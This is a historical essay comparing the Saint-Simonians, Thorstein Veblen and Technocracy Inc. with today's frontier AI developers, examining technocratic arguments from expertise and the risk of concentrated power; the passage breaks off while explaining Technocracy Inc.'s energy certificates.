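# Historical technocratic movements and the risk of concentrated power among AI developers

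## What technocratic movements are and why AI developers are compared with them

Technocracy is rule by people chosen for their technical knowledge rather than by election, birth or wealth. *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Jańczuk, 2026) traces the idea to the philosopher-kings of Plato's *Republic* and to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. The word is usually credited to William Henry Smyth, an American engineer who used it around 1919 for the coordination of science, technology and skill in running a nation's industry.

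A technocratic movement is an organised group that claims authority over public decisions because of its members' technical expertise. Since the 1820s, such groups have tried to govern, or to direct those who govern, in countries as different as France, the Soviet Union, Chile and China, some with considerable success. In the past two years, historians, essayists and at least one technology executive have compared the companies that build advanced AI to these movements, some as a warning and others as a recommendation.

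A technical elite is the small group that understands and operates a technology on which others depend. The engineers who run an electricity grid are a technical elite, but few people worry about their ambitions. Power concentration means that a few people can make decisions that bind many and that no one else can stop or reverse. A central bank's committee sets interest rates for a whole country, but a parliament can rewrite its mandate, so the bank has technical authority without power concentration. A military junta has power concentration without any special expertise. The worry about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, is that a technical elite might come to hold this kind of concentrated power, whether or not it ever said it wanted to.

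### Advice, delegation and rule

People use the word "technocracy" for three quite different arrangements, and a good deal of the argument about it comes from sliding between them.

Experts can advise politicians and leave the decisions to them. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower's White House called in the physicist Hans Bethe, and within an hour they had agreed on how to revive the American space programme. Karp and Zamiska, in *The Technological Republic* (2025), present the story as a model of trust between scientists and politicians. Bethe had great influence, but Eisenhower gave the order to go ahead.

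Elected bodies may also give experts authority for a limited task and keep the right to revoke it. Central banks and environmental regulators work this way, as do the cabinets of non-party experts that parliaments install in a crisis. For example, Mario Monti's government took office in Italy in November 2011 and resigned in December 2012, after Silvio Berlusconi's party withdrew its support.

Experts may instead claim authority because of what they know. Nobody can revoke this authority, because nobody delegated it to them. Technocracy Inc., the American organisation that made the word "technocracy" famous in the 1930s, wanted to abolish political parties and elected office.

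The boundary between lent authority and authority in one's own right is clear on paper but can erode in practice. If a ministry can no longer do its work without a contractor's system, it can hardly use its right to cancel the contract. An AI developer could most plausibly move from serving a government to directing it through this kind of dependence, which can develop without a political manifesto.

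### The argument from expertise

Movements with very different politics have relied on much the same reasoning:

1. Society is a technical system, with inputs, outputs and waste that one can measure.
2. People with the right training understand that system better than voters, politicians or owners do.
3. Those people should therefore decide how to run it.

Much of technocratic thinking follows from the premise that society can be measured. A technocratic handbook of 1933, quoted in Anton Cebalo's February 2026 Brooklyn Rail essay *Technocracy 2.0*, said that "the working of our great social machine is susceptible to measurement." In 1977 the political scientist Robert Putnam listed the habits of mind that go with this premise, and Jańczuk summarises them. Technocrats think technique should replace politics, and they distrust politicians. They blame most social conflict on misinformation,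 which they think analysis can clear up, and they rank productivity above questions of who gets what. Putnam found that these habits were not specific to the left or the right.

The standard objection is that the conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. Suppose a government is considering damming a river. An engineer can calculate how much electricity the dam will produce and how many villages it will flood, but not whether the electricity is worth the loss of the villages. That is a choice of ends, and knowing more about dams gives the engineer no better claim to make it than the villagers have.

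According to the political theorist Stefan Rummens, whom Jańczuk quotes, committed technocrats answer that decisions are legitimate to the extent that experts make them using expert knowledge of the common good. If such knowledge exists, it closes the gap in the argument. This is their real disagreement with democrats, who reply that it doesn't exist, or that citizens have to work out the common good among themselves for it to count as theirs.

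More modest technocrats drop the claim about ends and say that elected officials should set the goals while experts find the best means. This is a sensible reply, and much of modern government works this way. The economist Glen Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, argues that the division fails because choices about means contain hidden choices about ends. One of his examples is the matching system that assigns children to schools. Its designers took principles of fairness meant for a whole society and applied them within a single school district. The result looked neutral, but Weyl argues that in practice it mostly shut down the debates about desegregation, busing and taxes on which fairness in that district depended.

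Another of Weyl's examples challenges the premise that society is a machine by showing that people, unlike machines, respond to the plans made for them. In the mid-twentieth century, economic planners based policy on a historical relationship between inflation and unemployment. Businesses noticed and adjusted, and in the 1970s high inflation and high unemployment occurred together.

These failures support the point that experts who let the public judge only the final results will discover their blind spots late, after the damage. Weyl counts much of the technology elite among such experts, and also names research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Weyl picked the failures to make a case, so they cannot show whether experts govern worse than politicians on average. Weyl also grants that technocrats learn and seldom make the same mistake twice.

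### Who makes the comparison

The most developed version of the comparison comes from Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard. Lepore (2025), in *The Failed Ideas That Drive Elon Musk*, compared Musk with the technocrats of the 1930s, including his grandfather Joshua Haldeman, a leader of the movement in Canada. Lepore found the same impatience with elected government and many of the same proposals. But Howard Scott, who founded Technocracy Inc., had conceded that it had "no theory for the assumption of power", and Lepore thought Musk did have one. That judgement may have been premature, since Lepore made it in April 2025, while Musk was still cutting federal agencies for President Trump, and he left Washington soon afterwards without the savings he had promised. The family tie is also thin evidence because Haldeman died when Musk was two, so the comparison has to rest on the similarity of their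 ideas.

Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (August 2026) has a broader subject, "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, 2026, *Rule by automation*). Lepore calls this "automatocracy", not technocracy (Kirkus Reviews, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*). The book is a long history of people handing public functions to machines, and Lepore told Hedges that it is not specifically about AI (Hedges, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*).

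Lepore, a historian, objects to only part of that. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she distinguishes ordinary administrative machinery, such as the tabulating machines that have counted the American census since the late nineteenth century, from government by machines that belong to corporations with unelected owners. Most of the change happened by accident, Lepore told the radio host Michel Martin (2026) in *Author Jill Lepore discusses new book*. Pollsters switched from knocking on doors to telephoning because it was cheaper, and no one meant any harm. Only in this century, on Lepore's account, did a few heads of companies begin to see themselves as above the nation-state. Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'* names three of them as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Musk. The book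 is relevant to AI developers because all three run companies that train AI models.

The claim about drift has more support than the claim about intent, because the drift is a matter of public record, while the intent is inferred from what a handful of men have said and from the science fiction they like. Szalai, who admires the book, doubts that closer reading would reform them. She also finds the book's picture of the democracy under threat a little sentimental, since a badly paid worker hurrying to the polls before they close may not feel much like a participant in government by consent. That seems right, and it matters for any comparison because the system that AI developers might displace was never pure self-rule.

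In The Brooklyn Rail, Cebalo argues that the technocrats of the 1930s and today's technology elite both see technology as the force that drives history, believe that society can be measured and therefore optimised, and present themselves as the few who can save civilisation from politics. Cebalo's main example is the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible, and who later praised monopolies as the engine of progress. Cebalo concedes that, unlike the earlier technocrats, the new ones don't want to replace capitalism, which has made them rich, and don't need rallies, because they have enough capital and data to act without persuading anyone.

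Cebalo quotes Thiel, an investor; Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who favours monarchy; and Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who wants technologists to found their own states. This is a problem for the essay's argument, because none of them runs a frontier AI developer. The essay's opening scene also counts against its thesis, because Zuckerberg sounds as if he is seeking Trump's favour. At a White House dinner in September 2025, he promised 600 billion dollars of investment, and a microphone then caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted.

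*The Technological Republic* recommends what Lepore and Cebalo fear, or something close to it. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, wrote it with Nicholas Zamiska, the company's head of corporate affairs. Palantir sells data and AI software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Karp and Zamiska call for "a union of the state and the software industry". They argue that Silicon Valley grew out of military research, then wasted its talent on shopping and photo-sharing apps, and now owes a debt to the country that made it rich. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book, which drew 32 million views according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The summary called for American firms to build AI weapons whatever protesters might think.

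Karp and Zamiska want engineers to serve the state but don't ask that engineers run it. In that role, engineers would only advise the state and sell it technology. But Karp and Zamiska also give the "engineering elite" a duty to help articulate the national project, including the country's values, which is a question about ends. Any citizen may help answer it, and they say they want to start a discussion, so their claim is milder than Technocracy Inc.'s. Still, the elite appears to have this special duty because it built the technology, which is the old argument from expertise in patriotic terms. Priou observes in *On The Technological Republic* that Karp and Zamiska write a lot about how to organise technologists and very little about how to organise the people, which is an odd omission in a book about a republic.

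### Where the comparison is weak

Most AI developers sell subscriptions and computing services rather than ask to govern, and a customer who dislikes them can stop paying. The historian Lepore agreed when Martin suggested to her that nobody has to use these systems. Commercial motives also explain much of what looks like ideology. Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026) rejects Karp and Zamiska's complaint that Silicon Valley shuns government work, pointing out that every large technology firm already does it and that together they hold tens of billions of dollars in military contracts. Google let one Pentagon AI contract lapse in 2018 after its employees protested, then pursued similar ones once the protest had died down. On this reading, Google and Palantir differ more in branding than in belief, and both answer to shareholders.

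Their politics differ from the old movement's too. Technocracy Inc. wanted to abolish money and plan production centrally, whereas the strain Lepore finds in Silicon Valley is libertarian and goes back to a 1996 manifesto declaring that there would be no laws in cyberspace. Penguin, Lepore's publisher, describes the architects of the artificial state as having "no theory of governance". The executives in Lepore's account have the means of getting into power that the technocrats of the 1930s lacked, but they have no plan for governing to match the technocrats' detailed one. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff discuss their book *Muskism* and treat Musk as the pioneer of a new form of capitalism that fuses technology with political power. If they are right, the railway and oil magnates may be closer predecessors than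 any society of engineers.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI developers are a technocratic movement, but weaker reasons to stop worrying about power concentration, which depends on what people can do rather than what they have asked for. Jańczuk draws on a point from the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika that people may seek the most capable AI because it brings a strategic advantage. Earlier experts who wanted power needed officials, soldiers and workers to cooperate. In an AI-enabled coup, people would seize power illegitimately with far fewer human supporters, because AI systems would do work that otherwise needs many people.

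### Five questions for every case

A French sect of the 1820s and an American software company have little in common on the surface, so comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

1. What did the group claim? Advising a ruler is a smaller claim than replacing one, and a group's claim can grow as its standing does.
2. What resource did it hold? Knowledge by itself is a poor bargaining chip if others can get it elsewhere. Control of a weapon, a budget or a machine that everyone needs is a much better one.
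3. Who sponsored it? A sponsor is a ruler, party, army or source of money that gives experts power they could not win themselves. Sponsors can also drop their experts.
4. What checked it? A check is anything that limits a group's power: courts, rivals, elections, public ridicule, or a staff that refuses to do the work.
5. What outlasted it? A movement can collapse and leave its policy standing for decades. Entrenchment means making a policy or position hard to reverse after the people who set it up have gone, and it is easy to miss if one looks only at who held office.

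## The Saint-Simonians in France, 1825–1867

Henri de Saint-Simon (1760–1825) was a French count who fought in the American Revolution, grew rich by speculating in confiscated land during the French Revolution, lost the money, and spent the rest of his life designing a new society. In *Histoire du Saint-Simonisme*, Charléty (1931) sums up the politics of Saint-Simon's first book (1802) as the claim that government belongs by right to those who know. The book, which the leading scientists of the day ignored, proposed a public subscription at the tomb of Isaac Newton. Each subscriber would nominate three people in each of seven fields, including mathematics, physics, chemistry, painting and music, and the twenty-one winners would form a "Council of Newton" to guide humanity.

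Bankers and manufacturers were more receptive. By 1817 the governor of the Bank of France, Jacques Laffitte, had secured Saint-Simon 10,000 francs a month for a journal in praise of industry. In *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, a hostile history of the school, the economist Friedrich Hayek remarks that this praise paid better than flattering scientists or the Emperor had.

### The parable of 1819

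In *The Organizer*, Saint-Simon (1819) asked readers to suppose that France suddenly lost its three thousand best producers, including fifty each of physicists, poets, bankers and clockmakers and, in the French text printed in *Textes choisis de Saint-Simon*, six hundred farmers. Without them the nation would become "a lifeless corpse" and need at least a generation to recover. He then supposed that France kept these people but lost thirty thousand others on a single day: the king's brother, the royal dukes, every minister, marshal, cardinal, prefect and judge, and ten thousand of the richest landowners. He thought the French would grieve, because they are kind-hearted, but the loss would not harm the state.

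In February 1820, an assassin killed the duc de Berry, one of the dukes on the list, and prosecutors charged Saint-Simon as a moral accomplice. The court acquitted him, and the case made him well known.

The parable is very good satire on privilege but a weaker argument about who should govern. Being hard to replace gives people a strong bargaining position but no better claim to rule, and the farmers on the first list are at least as indispensable as the physicists. Saint-Simon also understates the importance of the second list a little, since losing all its judges in one day would surely harm a country.

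In the same journal, Saint-Simon set out a plan of government. A chamber of 200 engineers and 100 artists would draw up public works, a chamber of 300 scientists would examine them, and the richest entrepreneurs would carry them out. Later he put the big Paris banks at the top, because bankers could see how the industries fitted together. Political questions would then have correct answers, reached by "scientific demonstrations totally independent of human will", and government would shrink to administration. The historian E. H. Carr found parts of the doctrine astonishingly penetrating and other parts astonishingly silly. In *Saint-Simon*, Carr also warns that later readers have read more clarity into Saint-Simon's sayings than he gave them. Much of the system called Saint-Simonian came from his followers.

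### A school becomes a church

Saint-Simon left only a handful of disciples. In October 1825 they formed a share company to publish a journal, *Le Producteur*, according to Weill's *L'École saint-simonienne*. Saint-Amand Bazard, a former conspirator against the monarchy, and Prosper Enfantin soon led the group. Enfantin had studied at the École Polytechnique, the state school that trained France's engineers and artillery officers, until his family's money ran out.

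Enfantin wanted the Saint-Simonians' ideas to reach society through the Polytechnique. The group lectured to the school's students and later sent free copies of its newspaper, *Le Globe*, to engineers and officers. The historian Antoine Picon (2016), in *Industrie et régénération sociale. Les polytechniciens saint-simoniens*, counts about sixty committed members and a little over seventy sympathisers among roughly 3,500 living graduates. Picon contrasts this with the "hundreds" of engineers in Hayek's account, though Hayek's English text has "some hundred engineers", which is not far from Picon's total. The converts were concentrated in the most prestigious branches of the state service. In the mining corps, for example, more than ten of the seventy or so engineers were convinced Saint-Simonians.

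Saint-Simonism attracted them partly because they were clever young men with too little to do. Landed families ran France, promotion was slow, and the state posted engineers to places where they were no use. Jean Reynaud, a mining engineer sent to Corsica, which had no minerals worth mining, called his job completely illusory. In Saint-Simonian doctrine, such men were the natural organisers of a new age. The movement also offered them a hierarchy based on ability, which was familiar to people who had been sitting ranked examinations since their teens.

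In public lectures in 1829 and 1830, the Saint-Simonians went well beyond their founder's ideas and proposed that the state inherit all private property when its owners died. A central bank would hold the country's land, machines and capital and lend them to whoever could use them best. One institution with information about the whole economy would thus replace thousands of owners guessing in isolation. Hayek thinks this plan describes a planned economy more realistically than most later socialists did, but he also thinks it would lead to despotism.

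When revolution broke out in July 1830, the leaders expected it to bring them to power. Hayek repeats a story that they asked the new king, Louis-Philippe, to hand over the Tuileries palace, saying they were the only legitimate authority on earth. They had a newspaper and a growing congregation, but no army or party, and no ruler had agreed to sponsor them. Enfantin was turning the school into a religion, with himself and Bazard as its two "Supreme Fathers", a college of apostles beneath them, and public confession of sins.

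Enfantin then announced a doctrine of sexual freedom, under which people of "inconstant" temperament could change partners. Bazard left at the end of 1831 and took several of the most capable members with him. *Le Globe* closed for lack of money. Enfantin withdrew with forty followers to a house at Ménilmontant, on the edge of Paris, where they lived in celibacy, did their own housework and gardened in costume while thousands of Parisians came to watch.

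In 1832 the authorities prosecuted Enfantin, the newspaper's editor Michel Chevalier and a third member, Charles Duveyrier, for outraging public morality. The whole community marched to court in costume with spades on their shoulders. The court sentenced the three men to a year in prison, and the household soon broke up.

The movement had lost its second leader, its newspaper and most of its credibility with the public before the trial, so the trial was not the check that stopped it. Picon adds that families and employers pressed members to leave, and that many were disappointed that its preaching had done so little for the poor. Weill complained in 1896 that histories of the school usually end too early, with the trial.

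### Railways, a canal and a trade treaty

The state took most of the engineers back. In 1834 the head of the roads and bridges corps wrote that several who had given way to Saint-Simonian enthusiasm had returned to "healthier ideas", and that the administration had no reason to regret rehiring them. Chevalier went back to the mining corps after breaking with Enfantin.

The Saint-Simonians found their opportunity in railways. The corps had a near-monopoly on public works in France and for a long time saw little point in trains. Engineers from the Saint-Simonian circle, among them Gabriel Lamé, Émile Clapeyron and Paulin Talabot, expected rapid growth and played a leading part in the first French lines, such as the one from Paris to Saint-Germain. Talabot later ran the company that linked Paris, Lyon and the Mediterranean. Enfantin, formerly the movement's prophet, sat on the board of the Paris–Lyon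 railway.

The Saint-Simonians had less success with the Suez Canal. After his release, Enfantin took a group of followers to Egypt and spent some years trying to start work on a canal, but he did not get the backing he needed. He and Talabot took up the project again in the 1840s with a study company. Hayek seems generous in giving the Saint-Simonians much of the credit for the later Suez Canal Company. They publicised the idea and paid for surveys, but Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former diplomat with a personal connection to Egypt's ruler, obtained the concession in 1854 and built the canal without them.

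Chevalier came closest to the role that Saint-Simon had imagined for the expert. He became a professor of economics, a member of the Council of State, which vetted laws and decrees, and an adviser to Napoleon III, who made himself emperor in 1852. By then Chevalier was a free trader. He negotiated a trade treaty, largely in secret, with the British politician Richard Cobden, and the two governments signed it in January 1860. France replaced its bans on British manufactures with capped duties, while Britain abolished most of its duties on French goods and cut those on wine. Chevalier supplied the plan and the negotiating skill, but all the authority came from Napoleon III, because the constitution let the emperor change tariffs by treaty without asking the legislature. The legislature was protectionist and would probably have refused. Angry manufacturers called the treaty a customs coup d'état.

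It is hard to say how much of this was due to Saint-Simonism. Graduates of the Polytechnique would have run many of France's railways anyway, and free trade was hardly an aim of the 1829 lectures. But Picon finds Saint-Simonian themes in these men's later work, especially faith in bank credit and the wish to join north and south by rail. Either way, their position had changed. A merchant could send silk from Lyon by train without accepting Enfantin as a Supreme Father, or even thinking about him. People who build and finance what others need can gain influence without converting anyone, which is also why current spending on AI infrastructure matters politically.

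### How the Crédit Mobilier worked

The most ambitious of these ventures was a bank, the Crédit Mobilier, which Émile and Isaac Pereire founded in 1852. The Pereires had belonged to the school and were cousins of the young banker who had supported Saint-Simon in his last two years. Ordinary French banks lent merchants money for a few months at a time, but a railway needs money for decades. Railways usually raised it from a small circle of private bankers, centred on James de Rothschild, who drew on their own fortunes and those of rich clients. The Pereires wanted to raise it from the savings of the middle classes.

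Their plan had five steps:

1. The bank sold 120,000 shares in itself at 500 francs each, which gave it 60 million francs of capital.
2. It used this money to found companies or buy into existing ones, taking large blocks of their shares and bonds.
3. When a company's prospects looked good, the bank sold some of those shares to the public at a higher price and put the proceeds into the next venture.
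4. The companies in the group kept their spare cash on deposit with the bank, which lent it to other companies.
5. Finally, the bank would sell its own long-term bonds to small savers, up to ten times its capital. A saver who bought one would have a claim on the bank's whole portfolio and would not need to guess which railway would succeed.

The fifth step would have turned the bank into something like the central bank of the 1829 lectures, with private shareholders. A single institution would have gathered a large part of the nation's savings and chosen where to invest them. In 1855 the government refused to let it issue the bonds. The Pereires therefore had to finance projects that would take decades to pay off with money that depositors could withdraw within days, and with profits that depended on rising share prices. While prices rose, this worked very well, and the dividend for 1855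 came to about 40 per cent of a share's face value. The brothers' interests spread to insurance, the railways of the south-west, a transatlantic shipping line and the seaside resort of Arcachon, according to APHG's *Les frères Pereire, acteurs de la modernisation économique*.

They needed the emperor's goodwill at almost every step. Railways required state concessions. The bank's business was founding companies, and according to Citéco, the economics museum in Paris, anyone founding a limited company needed permission from the Council of State until 1863, or until 1867 for large companies. Napoleon III had reason to help, since he wanted a source of credit that did not depend on the Rothschilds, who had been close to the previous regime. Karl Marx, who followed the bank as a journalist, thought it propped up the dictatorship and called it a "Bonapartist bulwark" in *The French Crédit Mobilier*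 (1857). He also warned there that the public notices a sudden crash more readily than a slow decline.

The decline took another ten years. The Rothschilds copied the idea in 1855, founding Austria's main new bank in Vienna and shutting the Pereires out of it. After France annexed Savoy in 1860, the Pereires tried to overcome their shortage of funds through the small Bank of Savoy, which had the right to issue banknotes. The Bank of France defended its monopoly and won. The emperor was also becoming less supportive of the Pereires, and in December 1862 he went shooting at James de Rothschild's estate.

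Property lending completed the Pereire brothers' downfall. One of their companies had profited from the rebuilding of Paris and then bought land for a new quarter in Marseille, which attracted too few tenants and buyers. The Crédit Mobilier had lent the company tens of millions of francs and could not recover the money. In 1866 the brothers doubled the bank's capital, but this did not restore confidence. In 1867 they asked the Bank of France for a rescue. Alphonse de Rothschild, James's son, sat on its governing council. The Bank lent them about half of what they wanted and required both brothers to resign.

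The Pereires' own property loans had made them dependent on the Bank of France, whose council only had to set the terms. Their rivals certainly welcomed the outcome, which can also be read as revenge. The railways kept running after the brothers had gone. Their banking model also survived, because bankers in Germany, Italy and Spain, some of them Saint-Simonians, had set up similar institutions that combined deposits with large holdings in industry. Hayek traces the close ties between German banks and industry to this model.

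### Hayek and Picon on the school

Hayek mainly objects that the school applied engineering methods far beyond the field they suit. Organising a whole society for one purpose also requires an authority to choose that purpose, and Hayek points out that Saint-Simon saw this clearly and accepted the resulting loss of individual liberty. When the school demanded a free press after 1830, it explained this as a step towards a later "legitimate direction of thought". Hayek even compares the retreat at Ménilmontant to a Nazi leadership school.

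Picon agrees that the Saint-Simonians earned the label of technocrats, since they despised parliaments, courted elites before the people, and wanted to plan the economy in the name of science. But he thinks the comparison with totalitarianism is exaggerated. The parliament they despised represented about a hundred thousand wealthy voters in a country of thirty million, and they hoped to free people rather than enslave them.

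Picon seems right about their intentions and about how poor the alternative was. But Hayek's argument is about what a central bank that owned everything could do to people who disagreed with it, and its founders' good motives would have been little protection. Nobody gave the school that power, so his argument was never tested in France. The Pereires' bank, the closest equivalent, faced a suspicious finance ministry and a stronger rival.

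The outlook lasted longest inside the state. Picon finds the same convictions recurring in the engineering corps for more than a century, though he doubts that there is a timeless "Polytechnique spirit". The main ones were that material progress can dissolve political conflict and that state engineers can judge such conflict impartially. In 1937 X-Crise, a group of Polytechnique graduates who wanted a planned economy, held a lecture on the Saint-Simonians and the school.

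## Veblen's engineers and Technocracy Inc., 1919–1947

The American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929) asked what would happen if producers stopped work on purpose, whereas Saint-Simon had imagined France losing them by accident. Veblen was already known for his study of the rich and their "conspicuous consumption" when he began a series of magazine essays in 1919 on who really ran American industry. He published them as a book, *The Engineers and the Price System*, in 1921.

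### The soviet of technicians

Veblen thought that technicians planned and carried out industrial work, while businessmen, acting for shareholders who took no part in production, decided how much of it to allow. A steel company, for example, could often earn more by running its mills below capacity to keep the price up than by making all the steel it could. Veblen called a strike "a conscientious withdrawal of efficiency", and he thought businessmen had been doing something very similar for years.

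Veblen argued that the big industries could not run without technicians to supervise them, so several thousand technicians acting together could halt production within weeks. They could then insist on an end to absentee ownership, by which he meant the ownership of industrial property by people who do not work with it. Legally, cancelling all company shares and bonds would probably be enough. A small council of engineers would run the economy, with separate parts responsible for resources, transport and distribution. Economists would advise the council, and it would exclude anyone with business training. Veblen called this a soviet of technicians, borrowing the Russian word for a council two years after the Bolshevik revolution.

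But Veblen wrote the chapter to show that there was "no fear, and no hope" of a revolt. American technicians were contented employees, scattered across the country, and had never met to discuss one. The public thought of them as "over-specialized cranks" who needed sensible businessmen to supervise them. Most Americans admired the great owners and hoped to live off property themselves one day. Few American engineers wanted the "rule by engineers" that Soviet prosecutors would later accuse engineers of plotting.

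Veblen also noticed that the technicians could not run industry alone, though they could stop it. A strike without the consent of the public and the active support of workers in transport, mining and manufacturing would cause some weeks of hardship and achieve nothing else. Those workers had their own unions, which cared about pay and had little sympathy with technical men. The technicians would therefore need a long publicity campaign and an alliance with labour before they walked out. Even then, a brief failure to keep goods moving would bring down the new regime.

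Veblen thought it more likely that the owners would first lose control of a failing industrial system and give it up against their will. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he never explains why owners in trouble would let engineers take over when they could ask the government for help, as American banks and manufacturers roughly did in the 1930s.

### Howard Scott and the Technical Alliance

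Veblen taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and hoped to gather a group of like-minded engineers and economists there. He attracted Howard Scott, who dressed like an engineer on a construction site, in a leather coat and broad-brimmed hat. By the autumn of 1920, Scott was chief engineer of the Technical Alliance, which aimed to measure waste in American industry. It produced a few studies, including one of the lumber trade for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union.

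The Alliance's prospectus listed seventeen people, among them Veblen and Charles Steinmetz, the most famous electrical engineer in the country. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970), a sociology thesis on the movement, cites a letter from a colleague of Veblen's who had learned that most of the seventeen were never consulted. Veblen himself had not been consulted, and he complained. Guido Marx, an engineer whom Veblen had invited from California to lecture, met Scott and could not believe that he was a trained technician. He advised Veblen to have as little to do with Scott as possible. The Alliance ended after a committee reported in May 1921 that Scott had refused to hand over its accounts.

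Accounts that say Veblen backed Scott therefore call for some caution. Scott's ideas closely resemble Veblen's, even in their vocabulary, though the Marxist writer Temple (1944) called them a "crude vulgarization" of the original. But Scott left out the long preparation that Veblen thought essential, especially the alliance with labour.

Scott largely invented his own career history. Friends heard that he had played football for Notre Dame, and members of the Alliance believed that he had a doctorate from a technical university in Berlin. He also described himself as the chief technician of Muscle Shoals, a huge wartime nitrate works in Alabama. In December 1932 the news magazine Time reported that he had poured cement there in a work gang, talked his way into a job designing a furnace, and lost it because he produced nothing. He then ran a small floor-polish business in New Jersey. According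 to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, a government investigation after the war had accused him of "gross waste, inefficiency, and shoddy workmanship". He spent most of the 1920s in Greenwich Village, explaining the energy basis of civilisation to anyone who would listen.

### The craze of 1932–33

The Depression gave Scott an audience. Walter Rautenstrauch, the head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, found him a room there, and in 1932 they formed the Committee on Technocracy. A relief committee for architects supplied 20 to 30 unemployed draftsmen to work on the Energy Survey of North America, a set of charts showing each industry's energy use, labour and output over the previous hundred years. By August they had finished about 150 of a planned 3,000 charts. Scott later said there were another 300 that were too significant to reveal.

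According to the theory behind the charts, Americans used about 350 times as much energy in 1929 as in 1830, while the population had grown only tenfold. Machines driven by coal and oil were doing the work that people used to do. But people needed money to buy goods, and most could earn it only by working. As machines replaced workers, the public would lose the means to buy what the machines produced, factories would close, and still more people would lose their jobs. Scott concluded that no reform of wages or banking could help, because the fault lay in exchanging goods for money at all. He called any economy that did this a "Price System", including the Soviet Union's.

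With perhaps a quarter of the workforce unemployed, this theory was easy to believe, and the technocrats claimed that their charts had pointed to a depression in 1930, a year later than it actually began. Scott was right that not all the old jobs would come back, but as Argyle (2018) notes in *The Last Utopians*, he underestimated how many new ones technology would create. He also could not work out how many jobs a whole economy would have from statistics on how much labour machines could save in a particular trade, such as making light bulbs.

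By December 1932 technocracy was attracting wide attention. The New York Times printed more than a hundred articles dealing with it in three months. A Los Angeles publisher sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and 40,000 more in the next two weeks. A shop in Monrovia, California, advertised a "Pre-Technocracy Clearance Sale". Bankers and editors invited Scott to dinner, though he would not tell them how an economy based on energy was supposed to replace the existing one. Sometimes he said that technocracy proposed no solution, and at other times he hinted to reporters that the mechanics of the revolution had to stay secret so that the enemy could not prepare for it.

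Newspapers began to look into Scott's past. The New York Herald Tribune published an inquiry, and professors at Ohio State University withdrew their names as sponsors of a lecture. To answer the critics, Scott agreed to speak on 13 January 1933 at the Hotel Pierre in New York, before about 400 bankers, industrialists, economists and artists and a national radio audience.

By most accounts the speech was a disaster. Listeners remembered Scott groping for words and sneering. The text that his movement later printed reads better, but it must have been hard to follow over dinner. Scott predicted that if present trends continued, 20 million people would be unemployed within eighteen months. Unemployment peaked in 1933 at about 13 million. He told the guests that any decisive change was up to "those who control the policies of this country", presumably the same people he was proposing to make redundant.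 Just before wishing everyone a happy landing, he admitted that Technocracy had no theory of how to take power, an admission Lepore later picked out. According to Time's *Technocracy's Week*, he then scowled at questioners and refused to answer them. The same issue quoted the American Engineering Council, which spoke for the country's engineering societies, calling technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated".

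Press opinion was already mostly hostile before Scott's speech, which historians often treat as the turning point. The sociologist Henry Elsner counted the articles in the New York Times and the Detroit News that took a side, and Adair reprints his figures. Between 25 December and 7 January, before Scott spoke, 7 articles were in favour and 19 against. In the two weeks after the week of the speech, 10 were in favour and 23 against. These numbers are small, but they don't show that the speech made opinion more hostile. It may instead have ended people's curiosity, since Scott had nothing new to tell them.

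The speech did more damage inside Columbia. Time reported that the university's president, Nicholas Murray Butler, had written in his annual report that any serious study would have to take the technocrats' data into account. On 18 January Butler denied any academic connection and said Columbia had only lent them space. Within a week Rautenstrauch and three other leading members had resigned from the group, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's pronouncements. Scott kept the group's name after they left, but the survey stayed at Columbia.

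### How energy certificates would work

Scott turned his half of the movement into Technocracy Inc., whose members studied a textbook that is now online as the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010). It describes the "Technate", a single organisation that would run every industry and public service in North America. Its model was the engineering side of the Bell Telephone system, where 300,000 people kept a continent's telephones working under a chief engineer who was not elected. Superiors who knew the job would appoint everyone and demote those who did it badly. This is a reasonable way to run a telephone network, where a dead line quickly reveals a mistake, but it is harder to tell when a government is building the wrong things.

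Under Technocracy Inc.'s plan, energy certificates would replace money. Controllers would work out how much energy the continent could use over the next two years, subtract what was needed for roads, schools, hospitals and new factories, and divide the rest equally among all adults as certificates. Nobody could save, lend or sell them, and any left unspent after the two years would lapse. Goods would be priced by the energy used to make them.

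The movement's pamphlet *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) follows one purchase through the system. A worker with 13,090 units buys size 11 shoes for 23 units. The used certificate then goes to a central office, showing the time of the sale to the minute, the buyer's sex, age group and home district, and the department of the steelworks where the buyer works. The textbook compares the resulting records to the control panel of a power station. The technocrats presented this as bookkeeping and do not seem to have worried about what else a government might do with a record of everyone's purchases.

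To see what the certificates measure, suppose a town of 100 adults has 10 million kilogram-calories (the "calories" of food labels) a day for making consumer goods. Each adult then gets 100,000 a day, the textbook's own illustrative figure, or 73 million over two years. A pair of shoes that takes 20,000 to make uses 20,000 of the buyer's allotment, and so does a lamp that takes 20,000.

Suppose the planners set aside 1 million units of energy for shoes and lamps. That is enough for fifty articles in any mixture, so energy use gives them no reason to prefer one mixture to another. If they make 25 of each, and 40 people come in for shoes and 10 for lamps, the certificates will record 25 pairs of shoes and 10 lamps. The planners can see that the shoes ran out and can make more next time, so the technocrats were right to think that planners could learn something about demand from such records.

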